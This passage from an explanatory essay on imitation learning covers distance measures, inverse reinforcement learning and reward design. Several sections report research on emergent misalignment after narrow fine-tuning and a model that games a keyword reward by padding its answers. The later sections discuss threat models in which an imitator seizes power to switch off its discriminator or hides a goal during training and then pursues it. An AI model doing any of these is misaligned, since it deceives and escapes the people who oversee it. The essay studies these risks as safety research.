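De Haan and colleagues then looked for a way to find the real causes. If an agent has n inputs, there are 2ⁿ sets of inputs the demonstrator might rely on. They trained a single network that receives a list of the permitted inputs along with their values, so that it contains a policy for every set. To choose between these policies, the agent can ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations where the policies differ most, or it can run them and compare their total rewards.

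On the two simpler tasks, both approaches identified the right inputs. Choosing them by reward took tens of runs. Choosing them by querying the expert needed fewer queries than DAgger, which took hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other to reach similar rewards. On the Atari games, comparing rewards worked but querying the expert didn't. This is a problem for a distance objective, because comparison with the expert was supposed to make the reward unnecessary. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for doing well at the task.

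*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that the problem usually called *causal confusion* is better understood as a shift in the situations that the learner meets. On this account, a cue like the brake light does harm because the learner's own actions affect what it sees next, so the paper proposes measuring this shift and correcting for it directly. It accepts that the causal account is right if something unobserved affects both the situation and the demonstrator's action, in which case the learner can perform poorly even with unlimited data.

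The employer could easily be such a case. She may have spoken to a supplier by phone before answering his letter, and the folder has no record of the call. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that a learner generally can't identify an expert's policy under such hidden influences without further assumptions. It shows that two assumptions are enough in its setting, one being that a hidden influence fades with time.

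Other methods need less access to the environment or the expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents one that needs no access to the environment during training, but it handles only the case in which the previous action is the misleading cue. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to detect confusing inputs, then hides them from the learner, without querying the expert. It tests this method on two small simulated tasks. According to *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), much of this work diagnoses the problem but offers fixes that are heuristic or specific to one environment.

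Replacing demonstrations with comparisons doesn't avoid the problem either. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which the learner inferred a reward from people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. The learner settled on the wrong features even with many comparisons.

### Inferring the goal behind the examples

If copying the demonstrator is unreliable outside the examples, the learner could try to work out why she acts as she does. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain her behaviour and then trains an agent to pursue it. The five-by-five grid has only 25 possible goal cells. If someone walks to the top right corner and stops, that single walk suggests the corner is the goal, and the learner can then choose good moves even in cells the walker never entered.

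This only works if the learner can represent the right goal. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that carries a cup past a person. She pushes the arm away because she wants it further from her body. The robot's possible goals include features such as distance from the table, but not distance from people. Her push happens to bring the arm a little closer to the table, so the robot infers that she wants it lower.

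Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot check how efficient the push was. Someone who wanted the arm lower would have pushed straight down, so a mostly sideways push suggests that she wanted something else. The robot compares the effort of the actual push with the least effort that would have produced the same change in the features it knows. The bigger the gap, the less it learns from the push. The method can detect that a goal is missing but doesn't supply it. In recordings of 12 people correcting a robot arm, measured efficiency was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature they meant to correct.

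*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a deeper difficulty, which remains even if the learner can represent every possible goal. People make mistakes, so their behaviour depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it. The paper calls the second part a *planner*, a function p that turns a reward R into a policy. A pair (p, R) explains the employer's policy ρ if p(R) = ρ. An observer sees only ρ and has to infer both p and R.

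Suppose the employer always declines invitations for Sundays. One explanation is that she is rational and values a free Sunday. Another is that she is *anti-rational*, always choosing the option she considers worst, and would love to work on Sundays.

| | Reward R | Reward −R |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 |
| Decline | 1 | −1 |

A rational person with reward R chooses the option with the highest reward, and an anti-rational person with reward −R chooses the one with the lowest, so both decline Sunday engagements. More generally, for any planner p, if −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R), and the two pairs always predict the same behaviour. But an assistant designed to help this person will act very differently depending on which explanation it uses. It will keep her Sundays free under the first, but fill them with engagements under the second,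 because it will conclude that she has been failing to get what she wants.

She could also act the same way regardless of what she wants, in which case her behaviour is no evidence about her goals. For any reward, there is a planner that produces ρ. More observations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arose. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

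Under Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of simplicity, a preference for simpler explanations gives a learner almost no reason to reject the anti-rational employer, even if that explanation seems far-fetched. They define the simplicity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and (−p, −R) is almost exactly as simple as (p, R) because two minus signs turn one into the other.

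Choosing the simplest pair may even give the wrong answer. Any pair that explains the policy is enough to reproduce it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The pair "does what she does, wants nothing" is close to this minimum. A sensible account of her goals and mistakes needs much more information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

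This last part of the argument is weaker than the rest because Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs are simple but only conjecture that the sensible pair is complex. Program length also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann have to restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name.

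Armstrong and Mindermann hope the problem can be solved with a few assumptions about people and enough data. People constantly judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*.

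Many methods for inferring rewards make the modest assumption that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they make mistakes but are more likely to choose an option the more they value it. This rules out the anti-rational employer, because if she wanted to work on Sundays, she would accept more often than she declined. Her other goals are harder to separate from her mistakes. If she forgets to renew the insurance every year, a learner that expects only random slips will conclude that she doesn't want insurance. Assuming that people tend to forget annual tasks would help, but people have many such tendencies, which vary in strength from person to person.

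Knowing how someone reaches a decision can also help an observer infer what they want. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls a bet at poker, either to win money or to let her opponent Bob win it so that he will like her. If she calculated the odds from the cards, she presumably thought she would win. If she ignored the cards and judged from Bob's confidence that he had the better hand, she presumably wanted to lose. The observer still has to know what these steps in her reasoning mean.

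The theorem matters less for an assistant that only copies the employer, because the theorem assumes that her policy is fully known, and a copier needs nothing more. Such an assistant will decline the Sunday invitations without knowing why, and it will also forget the insurance. The employer needs a theory of her mistakes only if she wants an assistant that doesn't repeat them, or one that can use her goals to decide about letters she never answered.

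### What a pretrained model adds to the examples

Designers may not have to write down all these assumptions about people, because a language model first trains on a very large body of text and presumably picks up many of them there. When designers later *fine-tune* the model (train it further on a smaller set of reference outputs), its earlier training influences how it generalizes from those outputs to other situations, and it sometimes generalizes very badly.

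In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models using insecure computer code as the reference outputs. The examples were about programming, but *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts that the training could make a model give broadly misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. Such a model could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so it hadn't just lost its safety training.

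*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the researchers fine-tuned on the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, even though only the context explaining the code had changed. A person would also judge a programmer who slips flaws into a customer's software differently from a teacher who writes them for a class.

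Later experiments found the effect with other kinds of reference output, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. It appeared in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, even when training changed only a very small add-on to the model's weights. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, though most of its answers were still not misaligned. Its average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

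A model that gives bad advice only about money and a model that gives bad advice about everything can both match a set of bad financial advice, so the examples alone don't determine which one fine-tuning produces. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* investigated what does, and found a small set of directions in the model's internal activations that bad examples from four unrelated fields had in common. These directions were already there before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

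To check whether the breadth was just a side effect of how training adjusts the weights, they also removed the same directions from the weight updates instead of the activations. The rate was almost unchanged at 26.6%. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning draws on a character the model could already represent. Consistent with this, spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more fields made the broad misalignment worse, much as an author might show that a character is untrustworthy by having them behave badly in many areas.

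Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found signs that the earlier training matters. A model's activations on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, to see whether any would lead to a policy that fitted the narrow data equally well without the broad damage. Such policies surely exist, such as one that gives bad advice only about money, but no schedule clearly improved broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

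Why narrow data generalises so broadly is still an open question, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), partly because researchers have tested their explanations on different models and training setups. The paper also cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or a different threshold. The rates of 40.7% and 27.7% are therefore not directly comparable. Some of the apparent misalignment may also be a general loss of ability, so the paper's benchmark pairs each harmful data set with a harmless one and measures capability alongside eight kinds of misaligned behaviour.

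Designers can try to fill the gap with a second reference, such as the model's earlier answers. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* summarises work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who used a loss based on KL divergence to look for ways of fine-tuning that avoid broad misalignment. A loss of this kind can penalise a model for moving away from its earlier answers on topics that the new examples don't cover. The original model can produce those answers on request, but they are only as good as that model.

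## How the choice of distance decides which mistakes matter

A limited set of examples leaves many policies at distance zero. But when the agent can't match the reference at all, every available policy has a distance above zero, and training picks the one with the smallest. Two measures can assign zero to the same behaviour and still rank imperfect policies differently. Designers therefore partly specify what they want when they choose a measure, even if they don't intend to.

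### A robot that learns to drop the blocks

In *Against mimicry*, on the website Arbital, Christiano gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials she stacks them in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail in almost exactly the way she does.

Most people would want the robot to stack slowly. Christiano argues that under many natural definitions of the "best" imitation, it should instead fail every time, because this maximises the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing, minimises the KL divergence between them, and makes them hardest to tell apart.

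The three possible behaviours are fast success, slow success and failure. The person's probabilities for them are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. If the robot fails at rate f, its probabilities are 0, 1 − f and f.

If the robot always fails, KL(robot‖human) has a single term, ln(1/0.05) = 3.00 nats. If the robot ever stacks slowly, the divergence includes a term that divides by the person's probability of stacking slowly, which is zero, so it is infinite. KL(human‖robot) is infinite whatever the robot does, because the person usually stacks fast and the robot never can.

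Two other common measures stay finite. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no behaviour in common. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M gives some probability to everything that either party does, so nothing divides by zero, and the result can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693.

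| Measure | Robot always fails | Fails 5%, otherwise slow | Always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(robot‖human) | 3.00 | infinite | infinite |
| KL(human‖robot) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Total variation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.593 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Total variation, success or failure only | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |

Christiano's claim about doing the same thing holds exactly. If the robot and the human act independently, they can do the same thing only when both fail. This happens with probability 0.05f, where f is the robot's probability of failing, so it is highest, at 5%, when the robot always fails. His claim about KL divergence holds for KL(robot‖human) but not for KL(human‖robot), which is the same for all the robot's options.

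Whether constant failure makes the two hardest to tell apart depends on how the observer is scored. Suppose an observer sees one trial, equally likely to come from either, and has to name its source. The best possible observer is right 97.5% of the time for any failure rate from 5% to 100%, because total variation is 0.95 throughout that range. But if the observer gives a probability and is scored by log loss, constant failure does make the two hardest to tell apart. The best possible observer's expected loss is then 0.100 nats, compared with 0.035 if the robot fails 5% of the time.

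None of the first four measures gives slow stacking a better score than constant failure. They ignore any similarity between the three behaviours, so a slow success counts as being as different from a fast one as a collapsed pile is. The last row of the table merges the two kinds of success, which changes the ranking completely, but only because someone decided that speed doesn't matter. If the blocks were on a conveyor belt that carried them off after five seconds, a robot with this loss would score perfectly while stacking nothing in time. Even without the belt, a robot at distance zero has to drop the blocks as often as the person does, which is once in every twenty trials.

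Designers can also put the decision into numbers. An *earth mover's distance* is the smallest total penalty for turning one distribution into the other, given a penalty for moving probability between each pair of behaviours. Suppose the penalty is 1 for exchanging a fast success for a slow one, and 10 for exchanging either success for a failure. Always failing then has a distance of 9.5, and always stacking slowly has a distance of 1.45. If the penalty for slowness were 20 instead of 1, always failing would again be the best option. The penalties reflect how much the designer minds each mistake, without describing how to stack blocks.

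Michael Cohen, who is more optimistic about imitation, did not see why a good approximation to ideal prediction would fail in this example. An imitator that minimises KL(human‖robot) in effect performs Bayesian updating, and he expected it to learn every human skill it is capable of learning. He accepted that too little data or a poor approximation could produce this failure. But he thought that wanting the robot simply to get the blocks stacked amounted to wishing for a safe general AI.

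His measure can still favour failure over slow stacking when the robot's abilities are limited. Suppose the robot can stack fast in at most 1% of trials, so that KL(human‖robot) is finite. The divergence is 4.18 if it fails in the other 99%, but rises to 4.33 if it fails in only 5% and stacks slowly in 94%. Slow stacking doesn't reduce the divergence because the person never does it, while each extra failure reduces it slightly.

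Cohen's objection is stronger if designers can close the gap in ability. *Against mimicry* suggests having the person operate the machine by remote control. She would then be using the robot's slow arm, so her demonstrations would be slow too. This removes differences between bodies but not differences in skill. Christiano has said he mostly had in mind an imitator of a person who works with AI assistants, which is harder to imitate than a person working alone.

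### Two good routes and a tree between them

The robot went wrong because it couldn't do what the person did, but a car can go wrong even when it can drive every route in the demonstrations. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) describe a demonstrator who steers round a tree, passing it on the left or the right equally often.

We can place the left-hand route at −1, the tree at 0 and the right-hand route at +1. If the car always goes left, it matches half the demonstrations and misses the others by 2, so its average squared error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. If it drives into the tree, it misses every demonstration by 1, so its average squared error is 1, the lowest of any position.

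With the same demonstrations but without squaring, the average error is 1 for both routes and for everything in between, so crashing into the tree only ties with avoiding it. If the loss only counts mismatches, the same demonstrations give an average loss of 0.5 for either route and 1 for hitting the tree.

Averaging is sometimes acceptable. If an employer gives some customers 10% off and others 20%, with no pattern, an assistant that gives everyone 15% may suit her well. Using squared error relies on the assumption that the middle of two good actions is also good, which is true of many discounts but not of steering left or right around a tree.

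A car that can represent two separate routes could match the demonstrator exactly by choosing one at random. A policy that can only express one central position with some spread around it can't do this, and Ke and colleagues ask how the objective should fail in that case. KL(human‖learner) heavily penalises the learner for leaving out anything the demonstrator does, so it favours covering both routes and the space between them. KL(learner‖human) penalises the learner for doing anything the demonstrator doesn't do, so it favours settling on one route.

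Ke and colleagues test this on a small choice problem with actions a, b and c. The expert picks a and b equally often and never picks c. The learner can adopt a policy that always picks a, one that always picks b, or a mixed policy that usually picks c and occasionally picks the others. Suppose the mixed policy picks a and b 10% of the time each and c the other 80%. Then KL(human‖learner) is 1.61 for the mixed policy and infinite for the one that always picks a. KL(learner‖human) is infinite for the mixed policy and 0.69 for the one that always picks a. Minimising KL(human‖learner) therefore selects a policy that usually takes an action the expert never takes, while minimising KL(learner‖human) selects one that copies only one of the expert's two actions. In Ke and colleagues' tests, the policy selected by minimising Jensen–Shannon divergence depended on how noisy the mixed policy was. They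 found the same split on a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre cell, where minimising KL(learner‖human) led to a route round the side and minimising either of the other two measures led to a route through the middle.

Ke and colleagues conclude that KL(learner‖human) is the safer choice when demonstrations vary in this way. But minimising the same measure makes Christiano's robot drop the blocks. It heavily penalises actions the human doesn't take, which keeps the car from hitting the tree but also keeps the robot from stacking slowly. Which direction of KL is better depends on whether the unfamiliar action is a crash or a slower success, and the divergence doesn't distinguish between the two.

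Designers also can't choose freely among these measures. Samples of the human's actions are enough to minimise KL(human‖learner), but KL(learner‖human) also requires the probability that the human would have done what the learner did, which can only be estimated indirectly from samples. When Ke and colleagues tried their method on simulated robots, training got stuck, and they had to mix in some of the task's true reward. KL(learner‖human) then led to higher scores than Jensen–Shannon on three of six tasks and similar scores on the rest. But the demonstrations came from a single trained policy, so the experiments didn't test the case with two good routes. In *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020) later tried different divergences for learners that see only the expert's states, not its actions. They ran into numerical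 instability and had to rewrite the objective to reduce it.

### Matching only some aspects of behaviour

A designer who cares about some parts of a behaviour more than others can build that preference into the distance measure. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor collects ways of doing this in Arbital's *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*. She wants to make imitation more efficient, because an imitator that has to reproduce everything about a person will spend effort on details nobody needs.

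One of her proposals is *moment matching*, in which the designer chooses some features of the behaviour and the imitator has to match their averages. For example, if a person answers a question with a number, a predictor could output a bell curve fitted to that person's answers, and the imitator could draw its answer from the curve. This reproduces the mean and variance of the person's answers but nothing else.

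Such an imitator can hit the tree even though the demonstrator always avoids it. The demonstrator's positions have mean 0 and variance 1. A bell curve with the same mean and variance puts the car within half a unit of the tree about 38% of the time, although the demonstrator never goes there. Adding "hits the tree" to the list of features would prevent this, because its average in the demonstrations is zero, but the designer would have to think of the tree first.

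Taylor also describes a less direct version that borrows from inverse reinforcement learning. The predictor outputs a reward function, which should make the person's actions highly probable under a model in which she noisily pursues that reward. The imitator then noisily pursues the same reward. It matches how often she moves between situations with different features, but not other aspects of her behaviour.

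Her remaining proposal is to add two scores. A *proper scoring rule*, such as log loss, gives the best expected score to a predictor that reports the true probabilities. The sum of two proper scoring rules is also proper. An imitator could therefore lose points both for giving the person's actions low probability and for getting certain averages wrong, and the designer would set the weight of each penalty. An imitator that can match the person exactly will do so under any positive weights. The weights matter only when it can't, and then they determine which errors count as worse.

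Taylor is unsure how safe this is. To the extent that an AI does a task differently from a person, it could be doing it dangerously, and a selective measure permits differences in anything it doesn't cover. She hopes that the errors in a crude model of the person, such as one that treats the person as noisily pursuing a reward, would not drive the system to extreme solutions. She wanted to see whether this kind of imitation could behave dangerously in a realistic case, but gave no example of such a case.

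### Learning the measure from the demonstrations

Designers can avoid choosing the features by training a second model to find the differences between the learner's behaviour and the expert's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) starts from how often an agent meets each situation and takes each action there. Two policies with the same frequencies are the same policy. The learner must bring its frequencies close to the expert's, and a classifier called the *discriminator* measures how close they are. Training repeats three steps.

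1. The learner acts, and the program records its situations and actions.
2. The discriminator trains to tell these records from the expert's. For each pair of situation and action, it outputs a number D between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the pair came from the learner.
3. The learner treats ln D as a cost and changes its policy slightly to reduce it.

If the discriminator is as good as possible, the learner minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of frequencies. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) describes the discriminator as a learned substitute for a similarity measure. The comparison includes situations the learner reaches by itself, so it also penalises the drift into unfamiliar situations that causes compounding errors in behavioural cloning.

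Ho and Ermon tested the adversarial method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure walk. They trained the experts on each task's known cost function, then hid that function from the learners. On the harder tasks, the method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few demonstrations it had. On the humanoid task it equalled the expert, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, in which a robot arm reaches for a target. The adversarial method needed about as much practice in the simulator as the experts had needed to learn from the true cost function.

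Older methods compared only features that the designer had listed, and Ho and Ermon note that these methods generally can't reproduce an expert's behaviour unless the designer chose the features very carefully. The discriminator removes the need to choose features, but the formula for its loss still determines how mistakes are ranked.

The block-stacking robot would still learn to fail. With equal numbers of trials from the robot and the person, the best discriminator gives a slow success D = 1, since only the robot produces them, and ln 1 = 0 is the highest possible cost. A failure could have come from the person, so its D is f/(f + 0.05), always less than 1. The robot can therefore lower its cost by replacing slow successes with failures until it always fails. Ke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adversarial imitation tended to steer between two good routes, much like behavioural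 cloning.

### A demonstrator who makes herself easier to copy

In all these methods, the person demonstrates and only the machine adjusts. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes letting the person adjust as well. His scheme involves Hugh, a human; Arthur, the AI system that should learn the task; and Eva, another AI system that acts as the discriminator.

In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task and Eva tries to tell which attempt is whose. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, but all he knows about the task is what he can learn from Eva's verdicts. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur, but he must always complete the task. The rounds continue until at least one of them can't improve.

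Suppose Hugh, a person, and Arthur, a robot, each stack blocks, and Eva tries to tell which of them did it. At first Hugh takes three seconds, and Eva recognises him by his speed. He then slows to ten seconds. Eva also learns that every collapsed pile is Arthur's, because Hugh always completes the task. Arthur can't stack quickly, and failing now identifies him, so his best way to pass as Hugh is to stack the blocks slowly. Eva can then no longer tell them apart, and Arthur has learned a behaviour that Hugh never showed in the original example.

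Nobody had to write down that speed doesn't matter. Hugh gave up his speed because he knew what the task was for. If the blocks had been on a conveyor belt, he could have kept it, and Arthur would have failed to learn the task.

The scheme can teach only what Christiano calls the *intersection* of Hugh and Arthur. Being able to do the task separately isn't enough. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but their intersection can't move at all. Christiano makes this precise by asking what must be true if Arthur fails to learn:

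- Hugh always completes the task and Eva can recognise success, so she can tell Arthur from Hugh.
- Her verdicts divide the ways of completing the task into those she attributes to Hugh and those she attributes to Arthur.
- Hugh can't find a way of completing it that she attributes to Arthur, or he would use it.
- Arthur can't find one that she attributes to Hugh.

If no such division exists, Arthur learns the task. Christiano infers that when the scheme fails, Arthur probably had no human-like way to do the task. To go further, designers would have to build up Arthur's abilities over several rounds of training, and Christiano is less certain that this would work.

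The argument depends on Eva. She has to be good enough to recognise success, roughly matched with Arthur so that training doesn't stall, and easy enough to understand that Hugh can see what gives him away. Hugh may need AI assistants to find that out.

Running the game for every decision would take too much of Hugh's time, so Christiano describes a version for everyday use. Arthur chooses an action, and the system usually carries it out. Occasionally, at random or when another program suspects an error, the system stops before acting. Hugh then studies the situation without seeing Arthur's choice. With access to Eva, he produces an action that he would approve of and that might pass for Arthur's. Eva sees both actions and guesses which one is Arthur's. Arthur gets +1 if she is wrong and −1 if she is right. Since he doesn't know which decisions will be checked, he has a reason to act as though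 each one might be.

Christiano finds the scheme reassuring because Hugh is the only part of it that aims at a result in the world. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, she can also infer that Hugh didn't choose it, so Arthur has a reason to avoid it.

Cohen was less impressed. The intersection of two agents can be weaker than either, so he thought the scheme might combine the weaknesses of both, or at least do no better than plain imitation. If plain imitation means copying a fixed demonstrator, this seems wrong for the blocks, where such copying teaches the robot to fail. His objection is more convincing if the demonstrator is simply told to work slowly, since copying her would then succeed without a game. The game is worth the extra effort when nobody knows beforehand which of Hugh's habits Arthur can't copy.

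Cohen also worried that Arthur could win by seizing enough power to switch Eva off. He then withdrew part of this objection because, in present adversarial networks, the discriminator affects the generator only through updates to the generator's weights, and the generator does not represent the discriminator as something in the world that it could disable. He left open whether some future design would bring the incentive back.

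### Rewards for resembling a reference answer

Designers of language models often have a good answer to a prompt and need to score other answers by how close they come to it. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists the usual ways to do this: a fixed program that extracts and compares the answers, another model that checks whether they agree, or the probability that the model in training gives to the reference answer. For mathematics, *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a reward of 1 if an answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. This works because people agree that ½ and 0.5 are the same answer, whereas they have no such agreement about when two letters to a supplier are equivalent.

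The crudest alternative is to count shared words. *BLEU*, a measure from machine translation, computes the share of an answer's word sequences that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It combines the four shares into one score and lowers that score if the answer is too short. Suppose the reference is "We will pay on Friday". The answer "We will not pay on Friday" shares five of its six words with the reference, and three of its five word pairs. "The money will arrive at the end of the week" shares one of its ten words and no pairs.

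BLEU can nonetheless work surprisingly well. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took about 900 prompts for which users had compared two chatbot answers, and checked how often users preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score. With five reference answers written by other language models, BLEU matched users' preferences 74.2% of the time. Two learned reward models matched them roughly 76% to 78% of the time, and always choosing the longer answer matched them 65.1% of the time.

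Agreement depended on the quality of the references. With a single reference from a strong model, it was above 72%, but with one from a very small model it fell to 60.9%, which is worse than judging by length. References much longer than the answers also lowered agreement, probably because the many unmatched words outweighed the useful ones.

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward for training. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the average of the eight. They trained on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, on which the untrained model's answers had been furthest from the references. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, repeated the comparison with 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and other benchmarks. Both studies used the Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.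 The table gives average scores on the four benchmarks of the 2025 study and the five of the 2026 study. The two scales are not comparable.

| Training | 2025, 3B | 2025, 7B | 2026, 3B | 2026, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 34.3 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 32.2 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| BLEU as reward | 33.8 | 44.6 | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Learned reward model | 36.2 | 45.9 | 28.8 | 37.3 |

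In the 2025 tests, BLEU did better than fine-tuning on the same references and came close to the learned reward model. In the 2026 tests, it did worst of the three methods. The choice of prompts may explain some of the difference, since Chang and colleagues deliberately used prompts that suit BLEU, but neither study isolates the cause. Chang and colleagues also found that BLEU did slightly worse than fine-tuning with a third model, Llama-3.1-8B.

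Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7B model, without knowing which answer was which. Counting ties in BLEU's favour, one rated the BLEU-trained version at least as good as the other in 67.5% of pairs, and the second did so in 52.5%. On two of three sets of factual questions, the BLEU-trained model was more accurate than models trained in the other ways. A good reference contains the right names and numbers, and an answer has to reproduce them to score well.

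Closeness in wording worked best for writing and code, and badly for mathematics and reasoning, where the same result can take many forms. Chang and colleagues also name multilingual tasks as a weak point. The way BLEU splits text into words works poorly for equations and for languages that don't put spaces between words.

Jiang and colleagues' own method compares less of the reference. The language model GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that an answer must cover and picks out keywords for each, which together make up about 15% of the reference. One part of the reward depends on how many of these keywords appear in the right order. A second part comes from short programs that check style, such as length and formatting. This method scored 31.1 with the 3B model and 39.8 with the 7B model, higher than every method in the table.

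Jiang and colleagues kept the same references and keywords but changed the formula for measuring distance from them, and the model did much worse. The original formula takes the longest sequence of keywords that the answer and the reference have in common, and divides its length by the number of keywords in whichever text has more. Suppose the keywords for a key point are "refund", "Friday" and "apology". An answer that uses each keyword once, in order, scores 3/3, while one that runs through all three words three times scores 3/9. The replacement formula measured only the share of keywords that appear, which would give both answers 100%. With this formula, the 3B model learned to write at great length to fit in as many keywords as possible, and its average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, well below the result with BLEU.

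## Using ordinary human behaviour as the reference

Each method so far compares an agent with behaviour chosen because it is good, such as a skilled demonstration or a well-written answer. Designers who can't specify the best behaviour could use ordinary human behaviour instead. For example, an employer who can't describe the ideal reply to every letter could keep copies of the letters it sends and use those as the reference.

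### What a person would do and what people want done

Suppose a customer writes to insult the employer. On a bad day the employer would send an insult back and regret it the next morning. An assistant that predicts her replies accurately will predict the insult, although she wants a civil letter. The block-stacking robot had a similar problem, since copying the person perfectly meant copying the person's failures too.

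But pursuing what people want can be more dangerous than copying what they do. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine a team that asks an AI system for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. The team might approve of a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies. It might not approve of a plan to multiply robotic laboratories whose rapid experiments damage the biosphere, even if they produced a cure. A human researcher given the same task would probably not find a cure, but would be very unlikely to endanger the biosphere. So human behaviour is a poor record of what people want, but it stays within many limits that nobody would think to write down.

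### Why a good imitator should not seize power

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that because of these limits, an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A system that did both would be such a poor imitation that an observer could easily tell it from a person. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, and an advanced imitator will probably be a good one.

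This claim is narrow, because an accurate imitator may still lie, steal or write insulting letters, as people do. The argument also depends on the imitator copying people well in situations its training examples don't cover, where many policies that fit those examples could behave differently.

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which involve some part of the imitator pursuing its own goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, pointed out that a system able to simulate human planning must itself be able to plan. A planner might find that controlling people is the best way to reach its goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects. An imitator that predicts the employer would give the routine her goals and options, and have it plan as she does, decently but a little lazily.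 The imitator would use the resulting plan only to predict her next action, and no part of it would carry out the plan for its own sake.

Another objection adapts an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Training might produce a model that has a hidden goal, imitates people during training so that the goal isn't changed, and pursues the goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a model would need beliefs about the computer it runs on and about how training changes it, and that a model can predict people perfectly well without those beliefs. They also argue that training would gradually remove the part of the model that plans for the hidden goal. During training, that part does nothing but pass on the output of the part that imitates people, which is a trivial task, so training should replace it with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. They admit that this second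 answer depends on the network's architecture and isn't conclusive.

Christiano suggested that a predictor might give serious weight to the possibility that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will slip in a harmful "mistake" at the right moment. Cohen and Hutter think the predictor would always give more weight to a simpler explanation. The beings would have to pick out our world and the place in it where the data come from, so it is simpler to suppose that the data come straight from that place.

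Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that continues a story about a superintelligence and acts out the ending. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that author won't produce a plan that works. This reply depends on how accurate the imitation is, and it would fail for a system that had also learned which plans succeed from another kind of training.

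### Learning to plan before learning human limits

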